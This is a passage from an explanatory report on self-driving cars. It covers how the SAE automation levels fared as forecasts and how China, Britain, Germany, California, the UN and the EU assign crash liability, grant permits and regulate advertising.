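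This history contradicts all four stage assumptions. Level 4 reached the public before Level 3, so the stages did not come in order. Waymo never sold a Level 3 car, so a company can skip a stage. Pony.ai, which had worked on Level 4 since its founding, tried to move down the scale in 2023 by setting up a business to turn that work into driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars. Huxiu reported that Pony.ai gave this up in 2024, partly because the car models it was working on did not reach mass production. A company with driverless taxis should have found this work easy if Level 2 were simply an earlier stage of Level 4.

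Treating progress as a single track fails because the level stayed the same while almost everything else changed. Waymo was at Level 4 with a few hundred cars in one metropolitan area in 2020, and it is at Level 4 with thousands of cars in 15 cities now. A forecaster who followed only the level would have recorded no progress in six years. The levels were also not evenly spaced in time, since Level 4 arrived before Level 3 and nobody has yet reached Level 5. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any conditions without human help would never exist.

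Forecasts of market share have turned out far worse than forecasts of first arrival. Most of those in the review put automated vehicles at 10 to 25% of all vehicles by 2030. One from 2018, which two of the review's authors contributed to, put Level 4 vehicles at 20% of the fleet by 2028. The United States has some 260 million cars, so 20% would be about 52 million. Waymo's 4,000 are roughly one car in 65,000, and if it reaches 20,000, the figure will be one in 13,000.

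### Has "self-driving" changed its meaning?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argues that companies have kept the term "self-driving car" but changed its meaning. In 2018 people meant a car, often a family's own, that went wherever they told it to without a driver, either aboard or remote. Now they mean a company's taxi service, with staff in a control centre who help cars that get stuck. Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled, even late.

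Brooks's list hardly uses the levels. Each entry describes a service that an outsider could look for, such as a driverless taxi in a major US city with fixed pick-up points and restrictions on weather and time of day, and gives a date before which it would not happen. This is a better way to write a forecast than "Level 4 by 2021", and several entries have held up well. He said in 2018 that such taxis would not be in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January he expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten this year. It has grown faster, to 15, but would still have to more than triple that number during 2027 to prove him wrong.

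The problem with Brooks's scoring is how he treats predictions that look wrong. He wrote that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would not come to a major US city before 2032, even in a restricted area. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years early, but he didn't mark the prediction as wrong. He had added a new scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where a predicted event seems to have happened but people are secretly helping. He objects that Waymo has "humans in the loop".

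A critic can fairly say that he is redefining the term in his own favour, since the 2018 entry doesn't mention remote helpers. He also writes that relying on them is "not what level 4 promises", but Barbara Wendling of the J3016 committee put taxis that get this kind of help at Level 4. A similar criticism applies to an earlier entry, where he said that the first, more restricted kind of driverless taxi would not come before 2021. Waymo's Phoenix service opened a few months before then. He might answer that its first service area was in the suburbs, but he again gives human help as his reason for not counting such services.

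Brooks wrote that people believe the cars get remote help every few miles. The Californian data suggest that such help is much rarer. Hubbard found 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. The count may leave out requests that staff answered while the car kept moving, so the true rate could be higher, but it would have to be dozens of times higher to match Brooks's figure.

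Brooks has a stronger defence, which he emphasises less. His 2018 prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, as with an ordinary taxi. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and reports that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. Because the original prediction included that condition, he can rely on it without changing any definitions.

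The form of Brooks's predictions also makes his forecasting look a little better than it was. "Not before 2032" can fail only if the technology arrives early. Nearly everybody was too optimistic in this period, so such predictions were bound to do well, and their success doesn't show that Brooks knew when anything would arrive.

### Why the dates were wrong

The optimism is much older than the levels, so they didn't cause it. The 1967 article in Popular Science predicted that the technology for automated highways would be ready by 1970, and researchers in the 1990s again forecast working systems within a few years. A better explanation has to account for errors by people who had never heard of the levels as well as by people who used them.

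Commercial incentives probably explain why executives predicted shorter waits than researchers did. A company that is raising money or defending its share price gains from announcing an early date and loses little if the date slips. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because researchers with nothing to sell were also too optimistic about how quickly the cars would spread. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that outsiders lacked up-to-date information from the companies and extrapolated from earlier inventions, such as smartphones and digital cameras. Unlike self-driving cars, those products did not have to handle sudden dangers such as a child running into the road.

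In their review, Agrawal and colleagues favour regulation as the explanation and call the lack of a consistent legal framework the most critical barrier. Only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022, from which they infer that more than half the states didn't permit it. Their own history of the industry contradicts that inference, since Google legally tested its cars in California in 2010, before the state had any law on the subject, by keeping a safety driver in the seat. Arizona let Waymo carry the public without a driver in 2020, but Waymo still needed five more years to reach five cities. Permit requirements have certainly delayed some services, but driverless cars did not become common in places with permissive rules.

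Rare events fit the record better. Most driving is routine, and a demonstration mainly shows the routine part. The rest is a very long list of unusual situations, which a company meets only by driving a great deal. Brooks describes having to stand in front of an empty Waymo three times on his steep street because it kept trying to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out over the tail lift. A human driver would have seen what was going on and turned round.

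Some rare events appear only when there are many cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe. Nobody would have noticed this weakness with fifty cars, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions.

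Many Apollo Go cars stopped working at the end of March 2026 in Wuhan, the first city where Baidu had covered each car's direct running costs. Huxiu reported that commercial service was suspended across the city, that regulators ordered companies to check their systems and that several operators slowed their expansion. Regulation was the immediate constraint, but a technical failure had prompted it. Parts of the service later resumed, and by November Baidu was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a further phased return.

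The levels also leave out cost. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxi services ever make a profit. In California that rate was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, at 4.9 stops per thousand miles, and Hubbard calculated that nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger. These two figures are more useful for forecasting how many cities will have driverless taxis in 2030 than an estimate of when Level 5 will arrive.

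## Who answers for a crash or a traffic offence at each driving level?

A driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist may have to answer for it in three ways. The cyclist is owed compensation, which an insurer usually pays. The police can fine the driver for running the light, whether or not anyone was hurt. If the driving was bad enough, a court can also convict the driver of a crime, though prosecutors generally have to prove personal fault. In an ordinary car, the person at the wheel is usually responsible in all three ways. When a machine was driving, a different party may be responsible in each, and in China, Britain and Germany the SAE level alone does not decide who that is.

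### Why Level 3 looks like a legal boundary

Level 3 is the first level at which the person may look away from the road, and it seems unfair to punish people for missing a hazard they were allowed not to look for. Wu Ziye's *自动驾驶首次被写入法律* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes Level 3 as a watershed for this reason. While the system is on and within its design conditions, it is the driver, and responsibility shifts from the person to the system.

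This is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't describe the law. The victim of a crash in a Level 2 car can often sue the manufacturer over a defective product. In some countries, the owner of a Level 3 car may have to pay a victim no matter who was driving, because owners are liable even when they are not at fault. A person in a Level 3 car also has to take over the driving again at some point, and the level doesn't determine when. Someone reading a newspaper in such a car is still the driver under German law, but would not be under the British scheme.

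### China: who takes the ticket, and who pays the victim

On 25 August 2026, China's national legislature held its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. The chapter defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that performs the whole dynamic driving task in place of the driver, within its design conditions. It doesn't mention levels, but in practice this definition draws the line between Levels 2 and 3. A car that only assists the driver counts as an ordinary car, and so does an automated car with its system switched off.

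Under Article 97, if the car breaks a traffic rule while the automated function is active, the manufacturer or importer must deal with the offence. A company that thinks the offence had nothing to do with the function must prove it. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) accurately described this as a rule about violations. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) presented it as a rule about who is responsible for a violation or a crash.

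Article 98 of the draft lets the police collect a car's data after a crash and requires the manufacturer to cooperate. Article 99 makes insurance compulsory and leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither article makes the manufacturer pay the victim.

Compensation follows the draft's general rules instead. The insurer pays first, up to the limit of the compulsory policy. If two motor vehicles collide, the party at fault pays the rest. If a car hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, the "motor vehicle side" pays, and it can owe up to 10% even when it wasn't at fault either. The draft doesn't specify whether the motor vehicle side is the owner, the person in the seat or the company when software was driving. The company clearly has to pay only if a defect caused the crash, as it would for faulty brakes.

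The Supreme People's Court took the same approach in an opinion of 7 September 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, the court told judges to decide compensation under the existing Civil Code and traffic law. Victims can claim from a manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reports that the victim may pursue both the driver and the company if a defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash in a car with driver assistance.

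A Chinese manufacturer can therefore owe compensation at Level 2, although the driver remains responsible for the driving. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes an earlier guiding case from the same court, in February, under which drivers remain liable when they use an assistance system, even if they leave the driver's seat.

The fines would be too small to matter much to a carmaker. Under the draft, the ordinary fine for breaking a driving rule is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases, with no separate scale for companies. Article 101 matters more because it lets the authorities suspend or ban a risky system, or order a recall. If one version of the software makes the same illegal turn in thousands of cars, the company's main worry will be losing permission to use it.

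The revision was still a draft in late November 2026. According to Wu, China's trials of Level 3 and 4 cars follow 2023 rules that make the organisation using the vehicles mainly responsible for a crash and require at least 5 million yuan of insurance. The first two Level 3 models received permits in December 2025 for designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing.

Criminal guilt is the least settled of the three. Pi Yong, in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, argues that existing Chinese offences fit neither the user nor the manufacturer well. Without a special provision, a user who fails to take over does not commit the crime of causing a traffic accident. Pi proposes a new offence for manufacturers that seriously neglect their duty to manage the safety of cars already on the road. Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, agrees about users, because they are entitled to trust the car to obey traffic law. But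 Wei thinks a manufacturer can already be guilty if it carelessly sold a badly designed system, even if nobody can explain how the software reached a particular decision. The draft revision doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### The reported ten-second rule

China also has a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes it as a legally binding minimum safety requirement for market access. Unlike the draft law, the standard uses the levels and sets different requirements for each.

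Sun Hang, who helped to draft the safety baseline, explained its main requirements in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026). A system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. At Level 3 it must also check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and able to take over. It uses at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, to judge whether the driver can take over, and each check may last no more than 30 seconds. When a Level 3 car has to stop itself, it should aim for the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car has to aim for a safe area, which Sun called a higher requirement.

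Ji Xuehong, a professor at North China University of Technology, said in Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that the standard also settles liability. By his account, the company is responsible for crashes the car causes within its design conditions, but the driver is responsible after ignoring a takeover request for ten seconds.

Sun's explanation contains no such rule. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) lists the standard's subjects as driving tasks, communication with the user, safety assurance and remote assistance, but not liability. A product standard would also be an odd place for such a rule, because it determines which cars a company may sell, while courts divide liability under the Civil Code and traffic law.

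Ji may have had a technical time limit in mind. For instance, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally requires a car to wait ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins an emergency stop. Such a limit is a design requirement for how long the car must keep driving. A court might consider it when deciding whether the driver was careless, but liability doesn't transfer just because the ten seconds have passed.

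Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the February draft of the standard required the car itself to reduce the risk if nobody responded, for example by moving out of the traffic and stopping. This counts against Ji's reading, because if the car must still reduce the risk after the ten seconds, a crash in that period could well be the fault of its design.

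### Britain: "self-driving" as a decision by the state

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published *Automated Vehicles* (2022) after more than three years of work. The report borrows much of SAE's vocabulary, but the Commissions chose not to tie their proposals to an SAE level. They recommended that a public authority decide, feature by feature, whether a car is "self-driving". SAE avoids that term, so the Commissions could give it its own legal meaning.

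To pass, a feature has to drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the car or the way it drives. A Level 3 feature may not pass, because SAE expects its user to respond to some obvious failures, such as a burst tyre, without being asked. German law imposes a similar duty, and French law expects the user to respond to emergency vehicles. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought all these duties were too demanding for people who have been told they needn't pay attention. Even fully engaged drivers often fail to control a car after a blowout, and someone who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren.

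A feature that depends on the user noticing such things could therefore meet SAE's definition of Level 3 and still fail the British test. A Level 4 feature could also fail if it drives badly. Under SAE's rules the manufacturer assigns the level, but in Britain the company has to convince an authority with a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

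The car may still signal the user to take over, which the Commissions call a transition demand. The signal must reach more than one sense, for example through sound and vibration, and give the user enough time to understand the traffic. If nobody takes over, the car must reduce the danger, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane. The Commissions found no clear evidence on how much time the user needs. Reviews suggested that ten seconds may be adequate, but the Commissions left it to the company to justify a figure for each feature and to the regulator to check it.

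Once such a feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for speeding, dangerous driving or running a red light. The Commissions would not let users sleep, and users still have the duties that don't involve driving, such as arranging insurance and, as the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* mentions, making sure that children wear seat belts.

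The company that put the car forward for authorisation becomes the Authorised Self-Driving Entity and answers for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, a regulator investigates and can impose sanctions. Those in the two Commissions' full report include warnings, civil penalties and withdrawal of the authorisation. The aim is to correct the software, which fining a driver would not do. The Commissions also proposed making it a crime for companies and senior managers to hide safety information from the regulator, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

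Under an Act of 2018, the insurer compensates victims directly if a listed car was driving itself. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault or wait until responsibility is settled. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Parliament adopted most of the scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024. Much of the Act can't take effect until ministers write detailed regulations and bring the relevant parts into force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, nobody in a private car has the new immunity yet, whatever level the manufacturer claims.

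### Germany: the driver stays the driver

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow what it calls highly and fully automated driving. The person at the wheel may turn away from the road while the system drives, but remains the driver in law. Drivers must stay alert enough to take over, and must take over without delay when the system prompts them to or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive as intended.

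Compensation depends much less on this than fines do. The keeper of a German car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. Drivers are liable too unless they show they weren't at fault. The 2017 amendment doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries under these rules to €10 million when an automated system was in use. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

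In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless cars (roughly Level 4) in operating areas that the authorities have approved. The keeper's liability stays the same, but a "technical supervisor" replaces the driver. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch the system off remotely, and doesn't have to watch every car continuously. Unlike a driver, the supervisor isn't presumed to be at fault after a crash.

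### Does calling a system Level 2 protect its maker?

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and off the end of the road into a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

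If the driving level determined who was responsible, only McGee would have had to pay. He had been looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had overstated what Autopilot could do.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

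The Florida case shows that "Level 2" is not a complete defence. At that level McGee was responsible for watching the road, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible for how it had designed and sold a system that relied on him to do so. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, however, and in 2023 two Californian juries had cleared Tesla over crashes that injured people inside its cars.

### Treating the computer as a driver

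The Florida verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a product-liability case of this kind usually needs costly experts to explain what was wrong with the design. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler route, in which courts would hold a computer that is driving to the same duty of care as a human driver and the manufacturer would be liable for the computer's negligence. If the car ran a stop sign, the victim could rely on that fact without having to find the fault in the software.

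The proposal especially targets cars in which a person and a computer share control. The person would still have to take care, and a court could divide the blame between the person and the manufacturer. But the manufacturer couldn't avoid its share just by declaring that the person was supposed to supervise. After a takeover request, the person would have a grace period of at least ten seconds, or longer if the situation required it.

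There are two objections to making carmakers share liability, and neither seems decisive. Carmakers can object that they would be paying for drivers who ignore clear instructions, and that some would withdraw useful features as a result. Drivers might also take less care if they knew that someone else would share the damages. But careless drivers would still bear their own share, as McGee did, and it is hard to see why a victim should go uncompensated to keep a driving feature cheap.

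The ten-second grace period is easier to criticise, because it may be too short for someone absorbed in a film and needlessly long for someone already looking at the road. But with a fixed minimum, both sides at least know the minimum time allowed, which "without delay" leaves unclear.

It is harder to decide when the computer was driving. In Key Largo, Autopilot was steering while McGee's foot was on the accelerator. The proposal would shorten a case like this, but a court would still need the car's data, and probably an expert to interpret it, to decide whether McGee or Autopilot should have stopped the car.

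### One crash, ten seconds after the request

Suppose a woman is reading in her own car while its Level 3 feature drives on a motorway. As the car approaches roadworks, it alerts her to take over, but she doesn't look up. Ten seconds later the car, still driving itself, moves towards the hard shoulder, crosses into another lane without giving way and breaks a motorcyclist's leg.

The table assumes that China enacts its draft unchanged, that the British Act is fully in force and that the authorities in each country have approved the feature.

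| | China | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the motorcyclist? | The insurer first, then whoever was at fault; the manufacturer if there was a defect | The car's insurer, with no need to prove fault | The car's insurer, because the keeper is liable without fault |
| Who answers for the illegal lane change? | The manufacturer | The company, or possibly the woman, depending on the approved time | The woman, for not taking over |
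| Who might be guilty of a crime? | Unsettled; probably not the woman | The woman only if she had become the driver again; the company if it hid safety information | The woman, if taking over in time would have prevented the injury |

In Britain the answer depends on the response time that the regulator has approved for this particular feature. If it was twelve seconds, the woman was still a user-in-charge and has immunity. If it was eight, she had become legally responsible for the driving again two seconds before the crash. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed a defence for people who become responsible for a problem that the system created, which might still help her. The company would face questions either way, since the car is supposed to cope safely with someone who doesn't respond.

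German law sets no limit in seconds, so a court would have to decide whether ten seconds of reading counts as delay, which it very probably does. To get a conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove that she could have prevented the collision, which is doubtful if the car moved across suddenly.

Now suppose that the system switches itself off at the ninth second, and nobody is driving when the car drifts into the motorcyclist. Little changes for the German driver, because she was legally the driver all along. In Britain, the switch-off would be strong evidence that the feature should never have passed the test. In China, Article 97 applies only while the function is active, so the manufacturer could argue that it isn't responsible for the traffic offence. Wu reports that people in the Chinese industry are already worried about systems that disengage just before a crash. The draft lets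 the police collect the data that would reveal this, but doesn't say who is responsible for what happens after the system disengages and before the woman takes over.

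## How are the driving levels used in testing, approval and advertising rules?

California requires a permit to operate a car with a Level 3, 4 or 5 system on public roads, but not one with a Level 2 system. The manufacturer assigns the level, so the way it describes its plans can determine whether it needs a permit. Other regulators also use the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 to decide which rules apply. For systems at Level 3 and above, they increasingly ask for evidence of safety, which a level can't provide.

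### Tesla's classification of Full Self-Driving

In October 2020 Tesla released "Autosteer on City Streets", part of the package it sold as Full Self-Driving, to a limited number of employees and customers. The car could drive to a destination the driver had chosen. Tesla said the car could respond to stop signs and traffic signals and turn at junctions, as NHTSA (2021) noted in a letter to the company. A pedestrian would have struggled to tell such a car from a Level 4 prototype with a test driver, which does need a permit.

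Eric Williams, one of Tesla's lawyers, told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in an email dated 28 December 2020 that the feature was at Level 2 (Autoblog, 2021). A month earlier, Tesla had listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a separate letter, quoted by The Deep Dive, Williams wrote that Tesla did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system". Even the final release would therefore stay at Level 2.

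Under SAE's definitions this is a sound argument, provided that Tesla described its plans accurately.

Koopman (2021), in *Automation Levels for Vehicle Testing*, an essay he later replaced with a newer version, called this the "Level 2 Loophole". A company can present an early Level 4 prototype as Level 2 by pointing out that a driver is responsible for safety. It can later announce a change of plan and launch the product at Level 4, having tested it in public without a permit. Koopman objects more broadly that design intent does not change the danger to other people when a car veers into oncoming traffic. He considers prototypes most dangerous when they drive well enough to make the driver complacent but still need one.

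He considered regulating every Level 2 car as strictly as a Level 4 one, but thought this would treat mature products and unfinished software alike. He instead proposed classifying cars by what they demand of the driver. If an ordinary driver can use the system safely without special training, the car is a production vehicle. If the driver needs unusual vigilance or has to correct sudden dangerous moves, it is a test platform, and the company should use trained test drivers and convince regulators that the risk is low. A "beta" label would be strong evidence that a car is a test platform.

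The loophole argument is hard to prove against a particular company, because it requires showing that the company planned a higher level than it declared. Tesla's own marketing is some evidence that it did. From May 2021, Tesla advertised the system as designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). That describes a system well above Level 2. Tesla could reply that its letters were about one feature and its marketing was about a later product. But then the level depends on which future product the current software belongs to, which only the company knows.

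Koopman's argument about risk doesn't depend on anybody's intentions, and a later recall supports it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot, its older Level 2 system. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in its filing that the controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The problem wasn't confined to prototypes, since Autopilot was a finished product on general sale. The recall also shows that Level 2 systems are still subject to federal rules on defects.

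### California's rules since April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A draft from California DMV (2025) shows that the earlier definition of a test vehicle covered technology "capable" of operating at Levels 3 to 5, so a company could argue that its unfinished software wasn't capable yet. The new definition, in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at those levels. Having a person monitor the car and take over when something fails no longer affects whether it counts as a test vehicle.

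The DMV may also use any relevant information, not just the maker's word, to decide whether a car has a Level 3, 4 or 5 feature. That includes demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, and presumably a website that promises trips with no action by the driver.

These changes address about half of Koopman's complaint by making it harder to disguise a Level 4 prototype as a Level 2 product. But a company that actually intends to keep its feature at Level 2 still needs no permit, however demanding the feature is for the driver.

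A company above the boundary must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy the cars commercially. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy ones 500,000, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that a company that changes the automation level must apply to modify its permit, which brings more mileage and paperwork. If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the police can send the maker a notice, which the maker must answer within 72 hours.

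The mileage requirement can expose frequent faults, but it provides almost no evidence of how deadly a system is. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or 0.0006 per 50,000 miles. A system a hundred times as deadly would average 0.06 deaths over that distance, so it would complete the phase without killing anyone about 94% of the time.

California therefore needs other evidence, so the new rules require a safety case, in which the maker argues, with evidence, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of crashes or injuries. The argument must address at least 14 areas, such as testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and the training of remote staff. Companies previously had only a federal invitation to publish self-assessments, and Covington observes that these tended to be high-level descriptions of the product.

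The rules don't define "unreasonable risk". In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepts that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, and asks companies to explain which standards and methods they used. This lets officials reject a weak argument, but companies can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

The DMV also dropped the well-known "disengagement" statistic, for which permit holders reported every time the automated mode switched off during testing, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The department concluded that disengagements gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks about hard braking, cars that get stuck, and failures that stop the system from driving reliably.

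### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Levels 2 to 5. A company therefore can't avoid the order by declaring its system Level 2 rather than a higher level. The order covers any system that was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, including one that switched itself off a second before impact.

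The level affects how much a company has to report. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies report a crash at any of these levels if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. At Levels 3 to 5 they also report less serious crashes, including those with more than $1,000 of property damage. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car was towed away.

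These reports are useful for finding defects but poor for comparing levels. They don't include the miles driven, and even if they did, the counts wouldn't be comparable because the reporting rule is lighter at Level 2. Many ordinary cars also don't send crash data to their makers, so a company that collects it thoroughly can look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

### "Level 2+" and the advertising case

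Some carmakers and suppliers advertise "Level 2+", although SAE's rules do not allow in-between levels. They generally mean a Level 2 system that does more than keep its lane and its distance, for instance by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways or by following a route through a town. The extra features do not change the driver's job, but a buyer could easily take the label to mean "nearly Level 3" and conclude that a short look at a phone is more or less allowed.

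California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over the line about the driver not needing to take any action. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found that the names were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days each.

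The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had since stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension.

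Tesla complied but asked a court to overturn the decision. Its complaint, dated 13 February, said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Customers have separately sued Tesla over its self-driving claims. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), and they have asked the full court to reconsider.

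The level Tesla declared did not protect the company in the advertising case. If anything, it weakened Tesla's position, because that level means a driver must always supervise the system, which the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" doesn't suggest.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, voted for common rules on automated driving systems. The rules apply to systems that can perform the whole dynamic driving task within their operational design domain. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by Covington's lawyers, equates these systems with SAE Level 3 and above.

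The rules require a manufacturer to do four main things:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and dealing with hazards from the first design until the last car leaves the road. Auditors check it.
2. Test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
3. Write a safety case, which the authorities review.
4. Monitor the cars in use, report safety problems and store the relevant data.

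The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could tune its software to pass a fixed test, and no practical list of tests covers everything that happens on a road, although fixed tests would be easier to apply.

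A convincing safety case is harder to write for some newer systems, which use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to choosing a manoeuvre. According to a Japanese paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), such models make it hard to see why a car did something or to find the cause of a crash.

Monitoring can compensate for some of this if it picks up warning signs before people get hurt. The European Commission tested how well two measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, using American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Those are good scores for such simple measures, but the records come from human drivers, and automated cars may crash in different ways.

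The rules for handing control from the car to the driver are also not yet settled. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed that the car should stop any film it is showing as soon as a handover begins. They also proposed that the car be allowed to take back full control if the person isn't driving safely.

### One text, two legal effects

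The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements because the agreements have different members. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain. It binds the countries that apply it, and those countries accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Carmakers have to follow it only in countries that have written it into national law.

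The June vote added the Global Technical Regulation to the UN's registry, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although headlines that month called it adopted and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect in about a month. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

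The United States voted for the template but has no federal safety rule for automated driving. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. China told the forum that its national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed requirements.

### The EU's earlier rules for driverless vehicles

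The EU had already moved towards basing approval on evidence with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has since been amended. The original version covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Its articles don't mention SAE levels, and a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere, would fit none of the three uses.

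The regulation is also stricter than the UN's about who drives. A person on board or in a control centre may confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive it in automated mode. If the vehicle has a driver's seat, control can pass between person and system only when the vehicle is stationary, which rules out the handovers in motion that Level 3 depends on.

Like the UN rules, the EU regulation requires a safety management system, evidence from the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in use. But it defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. This may be an easier standard to meet, because manual driving includes tired and careless drivers. Suppose drivers in a city injure someone once every million miles on average, and careful drivers once every two million. If regulators measured both standards by injuries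 per mile, a driverless taxi that injures someone once every 1.5 million miles would meet the EU standard but fall short of the careful driver.

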